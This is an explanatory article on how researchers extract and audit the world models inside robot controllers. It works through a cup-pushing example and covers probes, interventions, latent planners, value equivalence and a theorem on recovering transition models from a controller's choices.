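# Extracting and auditing the world models learned by robot controllers

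## What a robot controller may know about its actions

A robot controller turns what a robot senses into movements. In much current research, the controller is a neural network, a large mathematical function that engineers fit to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Some of these controllers also contain a learned model of what each action will do, which researchers call a world model. It might predict, for example, that a cup will slide if the arm pushes it near the base and fall if the arm pushes it near the rim. Extracting a world model means recovering its predictions from the trained controller, and auditing it means finding out whether those predictions are right, whether the robot's movements depend on them, and in what situations they fail.

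A controller that knocks over a cup may have wrongly predicted that the cup would slide, predicted the fall but moved without using that prediction, or predicted nothing. The accident is equally consistent with all three. More training data on falling cups might correct a wrong prediction, but it would do little for a controller whose predictions don't affect its movements.

### An arm, a cup and some vocabulary

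A robot arm with two joints, a shoulder and an elbow, moves in a vertical plane over a table. It has to push a cup to a mark 20 centimetres away without tipping it. The cup is 12 centimetres tall and its base is 6 centimetres wide. A slow push tips the cup instead of sliding it if the height of contact h is greater than d/(2μ), where d is the width of the base and μ is the coefficient of friction between cup and table. With μ at 0.3, the limit is 10 centimetres. A push at 3 centimetres is safe, but a push at 9 is marginal because a slightly stickier patch of table would tip the cup.

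The *state*, s, is everything about the arm and the cup that affects what happens next: the joint angles and their speeds, the cup's position and tilt, its weight, and the friction under it. An *action*, a, is a command to the joints. A real controller issues many small commands each second, but this section treats a whole push as one action. The robot rarely has access to the full state. It has observations, in this case a camera image and the joint readings, and the image doesn't show friction directly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines a *policy*, the technical term for a controller, as a mapping from the history of observations and actions, together with a task, to a probability for each possible action.

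The *goal* is for the cup to stand on the mark. A goal-conditioned controller receives the goal as an input, so the same network could push the cup to a different mark. In reinforcement learning, where a controller improves by trial and error, the designer also supplies a *reward*, say 1 when the cup stands on the mark and 0 otherwise. Many such methods train a network to estimate a *Q-value*, Q(s,a), which is the future reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A network's *weights* are the numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes in turning a particular input into an output, so they change with every camera image.

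### A model of actions, and three things that resemble one

A *transition model*, written P(s'|s,a), gives the probability of each next state s' for a given state s and action a. For the cup, it might contain the entries P(fallen | upright, push at 3 cm) = 0.01 and P(fallen | upright, push at 9 cm) = 0.30. With such entries for every state and action, a program can predict the results of a series of actions one step at a time and compare pushes that the arm has not made. A transition model is useful because it covers *counterfactual actions*, which are actions the controller could have taken from a state but did not.

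The term "world model" is looser than this. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition and notes that people apply the label even to video generators with no notion of action. In robot learning, the standard form is a state-transition model, according to *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026). In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this precise by defining a world model as any approximation of the environment's transition function whose error stays within some bound ε. An audit also needs a model to be something that predicts the effects of actions. But their definition measures the model against the true dynamics, and an auditor must also be able to discuss a model that is badly wrong, so "the controller's own model" here means whatever the controller predicts about its actions, right or wrong.

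A representation of the current state is a different thing, though it often goes by the same name. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the most careful definition. It divides a network into early layers, which turn inputs X into activations Z, and later layers, which turn Z into outputs Y. The activations contain a world model M if some simple function, for example a linear one, can compute M from Z and the result matches a simple description of the world itself. For the arm, X is the camera image, Y is the joint commands, and M might be the cup's position and tilt. The network has a world model in this sense if a linear formula applied to its activations gives the same position and tilt that a person would measure with a ruler and a protractor. The paper's own example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents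 the robot's location on a floor plan.

Several further conditions keep the definition from being trivial. The model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read M from the input. The arm's joint angles fail this test because the sensors supply them directly. The model is *emergent* only if no simple function could read M from the output. It is *causal* if M determines the output or some aspect of it, and *local* if all this holds only for a subset of situations. Li and colleagues speculate that a local model is the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system. They deliberately leave the effects of actions to future work. A network can therefore pass all these tests by tracking where the cup is, even if it contains no information about what a push will do to it.

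A forecast of what usually happens is easier still to mistake for a transition model, because it does concern the future. Zhu separates predictors that take the current action as an input from predictors that do not, and points out that a predictor without the action averages over whatever behaviour was in its data. Suppose the people who demonstrated the task pushed at 3 centimetres 95 times in 100 and at 9 centimetres the other 5. The forecast is then

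P(fallen | upright) = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.025.

The 2.5 per cent figure is correct for the demonstrations but off by a factor of twelve for an arm about to push at 9 centimetres. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the same gap using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing (what tends to go with what) and doing (what would follow from an intervention).

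Reward estimates also look ahead, and a Q-value does take the action as an input. But it compresses the outcome into one number:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) [r + γV(s')],

where the sum runs over next states, r is the immediate reward, V(s') is the value of the next state under the policy, and γ is a discount on later rewards. A push that tips the cup and a push that sends it upright past the mark and out of reach both earn 0. Their Q-values are the same, and the number alone cannot separate a spill from an overshoot.

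### Four kinds of controller

A planner with a learned model is the most transparent case. One part of the system predicts the outcomes of candidate action sequences, and another scores those outcomes against the goal. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from a fresh observation. Control engineers call this loop model predictive control. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives the example of V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans robot movements towards a goal that the user specifies as an image. It uses a network that predicts how a compressed representation of the scene will change under each action. The model in such a planner is *explicit*, meaning that a separate part of the system outputs the predictions.

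Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. In model-free reinforcement learning, the training procedure adjusts the policy, the Q-values or both directly from experience, and no component is specifically trained to predict the next state. Any transition model is therefore *implicit*, and one has to infer it from behaviour, values or activations. In a mixed case, Zhu describes policies that are trained inside a learned simulator, after which the robot can select actions without planning. An explicit transition model shaped such a controller's behaviour but may be absent from the finished robot.

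Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are large networks that map camera images and an instruction such as "push the cup to the mark" to robot actions. Engineers build them by training a network on images and text from the web, then training it further on robot demonstrations. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy as π(A|o), where o contains the images, the instruction and the robot's own joint readings, and A is a chunk of several future actions. Most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion weights. Most are also what *AWM-VLA* (2026) calls reactive, meaning that they predict the next chunk of actions from the current observation with no explicit model of how the world will evolve. High success rates do not show whether they have an implicit model. Kadam and Parsa report that OpenVLA and π0, two widely used VLAs, succeed on over 90 per cent of a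 standard set of simulated tasks, but on none once the tester moves the objects slightly from their training positions. The cause could be poor prediction or poor perception, but the result makes a general understanding of what pushing does seem unlikely.

*World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) defines world action models, or WAMs, as models that couple prediction of the future with generation of actions. Most start from a network pretrained to generate video. DreamZero, with 14 billion weights, predicts upcoming camera frames and robot actions together, about seven times a second. Zhu's algebra shows why the predicted video may not come from a transition model within the controller. The joint probability of an action and a future observation can be factored either as a policy times a prediction of what that action will cause, or as a general forecast times a guess at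 which action would produce it. A WAM organised in the second way may display a cup sliding to the mark without having a component that predicts what a push at 9 centimetres would do. Some WAMs also skip the video when the robot runs. Fast-WAM learns from future frames during training but then generates actions without predicting them, and performs competitively.

### Whether a controller needs a model at all

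The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model. On this view, fast loops between sensing and acting can produce intelligent behaviour without any explicit internal representation. An arm built this way would watch the cup and lower its point of contact whenever the cup began to lean. It would not need to predict a fall, because it would keep correcting the lean.

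Model-based control is motivated by cases where correction comes too late. Once the cup's weight has passed over the edge of its base, watching does not help, so a controller that can compare pushes beforehand has an advantage. The psychologist Kenneth Craik had already proposed that minds run "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events when, in 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Richens and colleagues point out that, under strong assumptions, it establishes only that the regulator's policy must be deterministic, and that a constant policy would satisfy this. An arm that made the same push whatever the camera showed would therefore count as a "model" of the cup.

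Later work supports both sides. Model-free controllers now handle a wide range of tasks, much as Brooks would have predicted, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats explicit prediction and planning as optional parts of a robot. But Richens and colleagues proved that if a controller is competent at enough multi-step goals, an approximate transition model can be computed from its policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to less idealized settings, and *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) reports traces of state changes in a VLA's activations. These findings don't quite refute Brooks, who was attacking explicit representations, but they make it unsafe to assume that a controller without a prediction module contains no predictions.

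### Five separate questions

Asking whether a controller has a world model involves five questions: (1) Does its behaviour imply a transition model? (2) Do its activations encode one? (3) Does its choice of action depend on the model? (4) Do the model's predictions match what happens? (5) Do they still match under distribution shift, when the states, actions or robot bodies differ from those in training? The cup example shows that a yes to one question does not answer the next.

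Suppose that, over hundreds of goals, the arm pushes low whenever a fall would spoil the goal and pushes high only when a fall would not matter. An observer could work out transition probabilities that fit those choices, so the behaviour *implies* a model. Yet the controller might be an enormous lookup table from images to commands, compiled by someone who understood how cups tip. It would then have no intermediate computation where an observer could find a predicted tilt. Li and colleagues make the same point with a program that plays back correct tic-tac-toe positions from a table. The program is perfectly accurate but has no model of the game in any helpful sense.

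If a network replaces the table, and a simple formula applied to the network's activations gives the tilt that each available push would cause, then the activations *encode* a transition model. But the layers that issue the joint commands may use separate activations that carry only the cup's position. Li and colleagues describe the general form of this possibility, in which one half of a layer contains the model and the rest of the network uses the other half. To test whether the network uses the model, one can intervene by changing the encoded tilt and seeing whether the arm pushes somewhere else.

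A planner always passes that test because it picks the push with the best predicted outcome. But the model it uses can be wrong, even about familiar pushes. Suppose the designer trained the predictor to output a single expected tilt, using the usual squared-error measure. A push at 9 centimetres leaves the cup upright at 0 degrees seven times in ten and flat at 90 degrees three times in ten. The prediction that minimises the error is the average, 27 degrees, which is a tilt that never occurs. If the planner rejects only pushes with a predicted tilt above 45 degrees, it will accept this one and knock the cup over three times in ten. Zhu makes the related point that a model can predict accurately without being useful for decisions, since it may get nearly all of an image right but miss the part that determines which action to choose.

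A better predictor, one that outputs the correct probabilities for every height of contact on this table, would be *accurate*, but it might not be *valid* in new conditions. Suppose someone puts a rubber mat under the cup, raising the coefficient of friction from 0.3 to 0.6. The height at which the cup begins to tip drops from 10 centimetres to 5. A push at 7 centimetres, which the model correctly rated as safe on the bare table, now tips the cup over, but the model still rates it as safe if the training data contained no mats.

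The questions need not be answered in order. Richens and colleagues note that a controller may have learned a good model and still act badly because of planning errors. Its activations would then encode more than its behaviour implies, and a method based only on its choices could miss that extra information.

### What "reading the weights" involves

Investigators look for a world model by running the network on chosen inputs and analysing what it computes. Hardly anyone reads the model directly from the weights, because there are billions of them and none is labelled. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) is typical. It records activations inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two current VLAs, while they decode their actions. Richens and colleagues' procedure needs only the actions that the controller selects for different goals, so it works even on a system whose owner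 keeps the weights private.

Every extracted model depends on the inputs chosen for testing. If every test image shows the cup on bare laminate, the recorded activations show only what the controller computes for that surface. The weights also determine what it would compute for a cup on a rubber mat, but finding that out requires running the network on such an image.

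## Controllers that plan with a learned transition model

An investigator can give an explicit transition model any state and any action and record the prediction. In most current planners, though, the prediction is a *latent*, a long list of numbers that a network has learned to compute from camera images. The numbers are unlabeled, so the investigator doesn't know which of them, if any, describe, for example, the tilt of a cup.

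### The planning loop

V-JEPA 2-AC, the planner mentioned earlier, has the usual arrangement. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), an encoder E turns each camera frame into a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers per cell. A second network, the predictor F, has about 300 million weights and learned from under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated remotely. An action is a set of seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The system repeats six steps:

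1. The encoder computes the latent of the current image, z = E(x), and the latent of an image of the goal, g = E(x_goal).
2. A sampler draws many candidate action sequences (a₁, …, aₙ) at random.
3. The predictor rolls each sequence forward, taking its own output as the next input: ẑ₁ = F(z, a₁), then ẑ₂ = F(ẑ₁, a₂), and so on to ẑₙ. The hat marks a prediction. (F also receives the position of the arm, which the notation leaves out.)
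4. Each sequence gets a cost, C = ‖ẑₙ − g‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences between the final predicted latent and the goal latent.
5. The sampler keeps the cheapest sequences, draws a new batch around them and repeats this for several rounds, a procedure known as the cross-entropy method.
6. The robot executes the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new image and returns to step 1.

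Search settings differ between systems. The search in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) draws 300 candidates per round, keeps the best 30, runs for 30 rounds and plans five actions ahead. The controller executes all five actions before replanning, so prediction errors have longer to build up before a new image corrects them.

Suppose the latent for the cup had only two numbers, with z = (0, 0) for the current image and g = (2.0, 0) for the goal. The planner compares three sequences of two pushes, where a low push makes contact at 3 centimetres and a high push at 11.

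| Candidate | ẑ₁ | ẑ₂ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low 10 cm, then low 10 cm | (1.0, 0.1) | (1.9, 0.1) | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Low 5 cm, then low 10 cm | (0.5, 0) | (1.4, 0.1) | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| High 10 cm, then low 10 cm | (0.6, 0.9) | (1.5, 0.9) | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |

The first sequence scores best, so the arm makes the first push in that sequence. If the cup slides only 8 centimetres, the next image gives z = (0.8, 0) and the search starts again from there. Nothing in the loop requires the first number to represent distance or the second to represent tilt, though they are easy to read that way.

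If a tester overwrites the 1.9 in the top row with 0.9, the cost of that sequence rises to 1.2 and the arm makes the 5-centimetre push instead. A WAM's actions may not depend on its predictions in this way.

F still outputs less than the transition model P(s'|s,a), because it gives one latent per action and no probabilities. Training with squared error would push that latent towards the average outcome, like the 27-degree tilt that never occurs. V-JEPA 2-AC trains with absolute error, which the median minimises. A push at 9 centimetres leaves the cup upright seven times in ten, so the median outcome is an upright cup. With an ideally trained predictor of this kind, the planner would therefore score the push the same as a safe one and would not account for the three falls in ten.

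Before each movement, V-JEPA 2-AC's search scores 800 candidate actions in each of 10 rounds, or 8,000 in total, which takes about 16 seconds. An investigator can save the controller's predictions for the thousands of actions it did not take. These cover only small actions, because the designers capped each movement at roughly 13 centimetres to avoid larger ones that are rare in the training data.

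### From DayDreamer and TD-MPC2 to current robots

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier systems in its history of the method: visual foresight (2017), which optimised robot actions against a learned model, and PlaNet (2019), which learned latent dynamics from pixels in order to plan. DayDreamer (2023) taught physical robots to walk and handle objects by training a policy on rollouts imagined with a latent model, and the trained policy acts without search. TD-MPC2 (2024) searches at decision time, combining latent rollouts with a learned estimate of value. An action can therefore score well in TD-MPC2 because of a predicted outcome, the value estimate at the end of the rollout, or both.

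V-JEPA 2-AC has no value estimate and plans using only the distance to the goal image. It was tested on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in its training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. It grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent. Given two intermediate goal images, it picked up and placed the cup in 80 per cent of trials and the box in 65 per cent. Octo, a VLA trained to imitate demonstrations, picked up and placed the cup in 15 per cent of trials and the box in 10 per cent.

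In a test that came close to reading the model directly, the developers varied the arm's movement in two directions and computed the planner's cost for each combination. The movement that led from the start image to the goal image was 10 centimetres long, but the cost was lowest at about 5 centimetres. Either the predictor overestimates how far a command moves the arm, or distance between latents is a poor measure of distance in the room. The test cannot show which explanation is correct. Success at a task can conceal a substantial error in the model, because replanning lets the arm take another step whenever the last one fell short. In the reaching tests, the arm still ended within 4 centimetres of its goals.

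Zholus and colleagues scaled up the same design. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on data from 12 robot platforms, and gave the planner a single image of the final goal. On a real Franka arm, a common research robot, the largest version succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts at grasping, 50 per cent at lifting and 27 per cent at pick-and-place. The VLA π0.5 scored 5, 0 and 53 per cent on the same tasks. The comparison is loose because π0.5 received written instructions instead of goal images, but it doesn't suggest that an explicit model makes a robot better at every task.

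### Turning a latent into centimetres and degrees

To check a prediction against the world, an investigator has to convert it into something measurable. A *decoder*, a network that turns latents back into images, can do this. RoboJEPA has one, but its planner never uses it, and *LaLa-World* (2026) also leaves its decoder out when training its world model. Such a decoder can also add content that isn't in the latents. RoboJEPA's can turn five predicted latents per second into video at 20 frames per second, so it has to fill in three of every four frames. In a convincing clip of a gripper closing on a cup, the decoder may have added part of the contact.

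A predicted image that looks accurate is only weak evidence about the physical state. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, point out that images can match closely pixel by pixel while the physical states are very different. For example, a cup that has just begun to tip looks much like one that is standing still.

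The alternative is a probe R, which maps a latent straight to a physical quantity such as tilt. The investigator fits R on real images for which someone has measured the tilt, then applies it to predicted latents. Let p be the tilt after a push and z′ the latent of the image that the camera takes at that moment. The error in the predicted tilt then has two parts:

R(ẑ) − p = [R(ẑ) − R(z′)] + [R(z′) − p].

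Suppose the cup ends upright, at 0 degrees. The probe reads 12 degrees from the predicted latent and 4 degrees from the latent of the real image. This suggests that the probe accounts for 4 of the 12 degrees of error and the model for the other 8. The 8 is a rough estimate, because the probe was trained on latents of real images and may behave erratically on a predicted latent that no real image would produce. The probe's error and the model's error can also cancel, making a bad prediction look right. For a counterfactual push, there is no real image to encode, so the investigator has to fall back on the probe's average error elsewhere.

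A probe can be accurate on ordinary images and still track the wrong thing. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the blogger orikabeli fitted small networks as probes to the latents of LeWorldModel, a world model with 15 million weights. The task was Push-T, a simulation in which a round arm pushes a T-shaped block. The probes had an R² of at least 0.984 for the positions of the arm and block and for the block's angle. R², the usual score for probes, is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. But when orikabeli edited the encoder's activations to move the block, the probe's estimate of the arm's position moved by nearly as much. orikabeli thinks this is probably because the block never moves in the training data unless the arm does. A probe fitted to such data could locate the block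 partly from the arm, and would then be wrong when the arm slips past the block.

Researchers have had to write separate code for such checks on each type of model. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared tool, WorldModelLens. Every model must provide four functions, which encode an observation, advance the latent state, supply an initial state and sample a latent. Decoders, reward predictors and policies are optional. The paper lists TD-MPC2, for example, without a decoder, so an investigator would need a probe to interpret its latents. The tool can also replay a rollout with one activation overwritten. An investigator could use this to see how changing the encoded tilt after the first push affects the prediction for the second.

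Mounting the tool slows each step by about 12 per cent, and recording every activation makes a step almost seven times slower. Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions, so the tool's value for robot planners has not yet been shown.

### Probes and interventions on IRIS and DIAMOND

The study that applies these methods most directly to action-conditioned world models used Atari games, not robots. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two learned simulators of Breakout and Pong. IRIS divides each frame into 16 discrete codes, or tokens, and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise from them step by step. Zhang recorded activations for 10,000 frames of each game, took the true positions from the game's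 memory and fitted linear probes. For Breakout, the best layers gave these R² scores:

| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results, for the paddle position and the score, are the least informative. A linear formula can read both from the raw pixels, so they fail Li and colleagues' test for a learned model. The ball's position passes, but in IRIS the image encoder alone already reaches 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer, which does the predicting, adds only 0.02. These probes mostly found a representation of the current state and did not test for the effect of moving the paddle. Zhang acknowledges that probes fitted to single frames may also miss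 what the transformer computes about change over time.

To test whether IRIS uses the encoded positions, Zhang shifted its activations along each probe's direction, h′ = h + αŵ, where ŵ is the direction and α the size of the shift. The predictions changed more as α grew, as measured by KL divergence, with correlations of 0.97 for the ball and the paddle. Large shifts in almost any direction should disturb a network, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The direction does matter, however, because at α = 40 a shift along the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as a shift along a ball direction. KL divergence measures only how much the predicted probabilities changed, so it would not show whether shifting the encoded ball position to the left made IRIS predict a ball further left.

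Zhang also replaced each of the 16 tokens in turn with zeros, an average or a random code. The three methods ranked the tokens' importance almost identically (rank correlations above 0.92). The most important token covered the region of the score and the bricks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. All of these effects are on the simulator's predictions. The IRIS policy learns to play in trajectories that the simulator generates (*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, 2022), but Zhang did not test whether the policy's choices depend on the encoded ball.

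### Good plans from wrong states

Reading a planner's latent states is useful only if the planner needs them to correspond to real states. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind trained to predict the reward, the value and the move a search would favour for up to five imagined moves ahead. MuZero is a hard case because its training does not require the hidden state to match the real board or contain enough information to redraw it. It still equalled AlphaZero, a predecessor with the rules built in, at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

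The principle behind this is *value equivalence*, which Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined through the Bellman update. For a model with transition probabilities P, a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, the update is

(Tv)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s')],

where the inner sum runs over next states. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. Grimm argues that a model with limited capacity should spend it on what affects value, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that models trained this way can outperform conventional ones of equal capacity.

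Suppose a hard, low push leaves the cup on the mark 60 per cent of the time and sends it past the mark, still upright, the other 40 per cent. A model wrongly predicts that the cup will fall over in those 40 per cent of cases. If v is 1 on the mark and 0 everywhere else, and there is no immediate reward, the push is worth 0.6γ under both the true dynamics and the model, so a planner would rank it correctly despite the model's error. If the task changes to moving the cup out of the way without tipping it, an upright cup past the mark is also worth 1. The push's true value is then γ, but the model still gives 0.6γ.

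A larger set of functions allows fewer such errors. If v is 1 for one state and 0 for all others, the update includes the probability of moving to that state. A model that gets the rewards and all such updates right, for policies that together try every action, must have the correct transition probabilities. How closely a planner's model has to resemble the world therefore depends on how many different tasks it is used for.

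MuZero's model does not fully achieve even value equivalence. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 copies each for the simulated tasks Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 for Breakout. They compared the rewards that the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards that the same sequences really earned. The model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and the error grew as the policy in question departed from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero copes because its search selects moves by

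Q(z,a) + c π(a|z) √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q is the estimated value of the move, N(a) counts how often the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves, and c is a weighting factor. The term π(a|z) comes from a learned policy and steers the search towards familiar moves, for which the model is more accurate.

An investigator trying to extract a world model would most like to read the search branches that contain unusual actions, but these are the least reliable. The learned policy also accounts for some of the performance that one might credit to the model. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following the policy alone. In the three environments that He and colleagues studied, planning improved performance substantially, though they caution that the separate value network may explain part of the improvement.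 A model inside the decision loop may therefore influence decisions less than its position there suggests.

### Prediction error and control

Even when a planner's model predicts states, reducing its prediction error does not necessarily improve the planner, as Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers usually train a model to make the observed next state as likely as possible, then use it to choose actions. In the paper's experiments, the likelihood a model achieved was not always correlated with how well the controller performed the task. A model can be accurate on average but inaccurate in the few situations that decide the task, or the reverse.

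Suppose two models are tested on 100 pushes of the cup, of which 95 are low and leave it upright, while 5 are at 11 centimetres and tip it over. Model A's prediction of the rim's position is off by 1 centimetre on the low pushes, but it never predicts a fall, so it is off by about 12 centimetres on the high ones. Its average error is (95 × 1 + 5 × 12)/100 = 1.55 centimetres. Model B is off by 2 centimetres on every push, including those that tip the cup. Model A has the lower average error, but a planner that uses it may well choose a push that tips the cup, particularly because a search tends to select actions whose results the model overestimates.

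RoboJEPA seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Zholus and colleagues report that prediction error correlates strongly with planning success, and they recommend it as a proxy for tests on real robots. But the link weakened in a simulated task where the arm had to go around an obstacle. Smaller models often beat larger ones there, and a planner with 300 million weights did better than one with a billion. Training had rolled predictions forward only two steps at a time, too few for a long detour. After Zholus and colleagues extended this to ten steps and added sharper images, larger models did better again.

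The two studies are compatible. Lambert and colleagues examined the likelihood of single steps, whereas RoboJEPA's measure is the average error over nine predicted steps, in the same units that the planner minimises. A test of the model reveals more about control when it more closely matches how the planner uses the model. Some developers use the planner's success rate directly instead of a proxy. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), for example, sets the weights of its extra training objectives according to how often the planner succeeds at Push-T.

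### Models with physical quantities built in

A latent representation can work well for control and still be useless for inspection. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a drawback of compact latent models, which may hide the physical structure that safety-critical uses require. One response is to make some of the latent variables represent physical quantities from the start.

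Mao and colleagues do this in their Physically Interpretable World Models. Training ties chosen latent numbers to quantities such as position and angle, using only rough labels like those a noisy sensor might provide. An equation of known form then predicts how these quantities change, and training estimates its unknown parameters, such as mass or friction. For the cup, the equation might include the tipping limit d/(2μ). An investigator could then read the model's value of μ and compare it with a measurement of the table.

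Mao and colleagues tested four versions on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Donkey Car, a small self-driving racing car. The version that estimated the car's state most accurately had two stages: it compressed the image into discrete codes, then extracted the physical quantities from them. Its mean squared error was 0.03 with exact labels and 0.06 with labels blurred by 10 per cent of each quantity's range. A single-stage version with continuous latents had errors of 0.13 and 0.20. The learned parameters were close to the true ones for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but could not be checked for Donkey Car because its true parameters are unknown.

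The method needs an equation to start from, and Wang and colleagues warn that friction and contact are hard to identify from images alone. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, a separate, fixed controller chose the actions and the physical model only predicted their effects, so it was not the controller's own model of the world.

In *DexLatentWorld* (2026), a model predicts how a scene made of three-dimensional particles will move, and the planner scores each candidate by a geometric cost computed from the predicted particles. The system also computes the gripper's target position from these particles and the robot's known shape. An investigator can therefore measure the predicted gap between cup and mark without fitting a probe, in the same coordinates that the planner uses to choose. Because friction is not a position, it would show up only indirectly, in how far the cup's particles slide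 or whether they topple.

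## What a controller's choices reveal about its environment

A controller without a separate predictor produces no forecasts for an investigator to record, but it does choose actions, and a goal-conditioned controller chooses different actions for different goals. When the better of two ways to reach a goal depends on how likely the cup is to fall, the controller's choice between them carries information about that likelihood. Richens and colleagues built a procedure on this idea and proved a minimum accuracy for its results.

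### Finding a probability with either-or questions

The push at 9 centimetres leaves the cup upright with probability 0.7. Suppose an investigator tells the arm to push the cup ten times at that height, standing it up again after every fall, and offers two ways to succeed:

- Close the gripper first, then have the cup stay upright in more than k of the ten pushes.
- Open the gripper first, then have the cup stay upright in at most k of them.

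The gripper movement has no effect on the pushes. It only shows which alternative the arm is pursuing. The arm cannot improve its odds afterwards, because every push is the same, so the chances of success follow a binomial distribution:

| k | Upright more than k times | Upright at most k times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

A competent arm closes its gripper for every k up to 6 and opens it from k = 7. The investigator raises k one step at a time until the choice switches, and records the switching point as k*. For N tries, the paper's appendix gives the estimate

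P̂ = (k* − ½)/N,

which is 6.5/10 = 0.65 here. The error of 0.05 comes from the coarse scale. Any true probability between about 0.645 and 0.742 would make the arm switch at 7. With 100 tries, the corresponding range would be only about one percentage point wide.

The investigator needs only the arm's first movement for each value of k, so the arm never has to make the ten pushes. A binary search over k further reduces the number of questions. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state yields a complete transition model.

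### The theorem and its premises

The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. *The environment* has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the controller observes the full state.
2. *The goals* are sequences of subgoals. Each subgoal is a condition on the state and action that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may also offer several sequences joined by "or". Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
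3. *The controller* is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.
4. *Its failure rate* is at most δ relative to the best possible controller, for every goal of depth up to n. If the best controller would achieve a goal 40 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must achieve it at least 36 per cent of the time.

Under these assumptions, the controller's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

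|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.23 at n = 10 and 0.07 at n = 100. The depth n counts subgoals, not tries. Each try takes two subgoals, one for making the push and one for its outcome, and the first movement adds another. The ten-push goal therefore has a depth of 21 and a bound of about 0.15. The proof of this bound uses the simpler estimate k*/N, which happens to be exactly right in the example. The half-step correction comes from a second derivation, for small δ and many tries, where the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

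The failure rate matters because a controller can make a wrong choice and stay within that rate when the alternatives are nearly even. At k = 7, closing the gripper would lower the arm's chance of success from 0.62 to 0.38, a loss of 38 per cent. A wrong choice at any other k would lose more, so an arm with a failure rate below 0.38 on these goals must switch at exactly 7. Even a very poor controller reveals a great deal if its goals are long enough, since for any δ below 1 the bound falls towards zero as n grows. For the same precision, a controller with δ = 0.9 needs goals about nine times as deep as one with δ = 0.1.

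Rare events are harder to recover. The push at 3 centimetres tips the cup one time in a hundred. At n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for that probability is 0.015, larger than the probability itself. Even a perfect controller would choose as if the cup never fell unless the goal included at least 69 pushes, because with fewer pushes the cup probably won't fall at all. Richens and colleagues note that a controller with limited depth or some failures need not learn such transitions. This is a serious weakness in a safety audit because many accidents are rare transitions.

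### Why one step or one task is not enough

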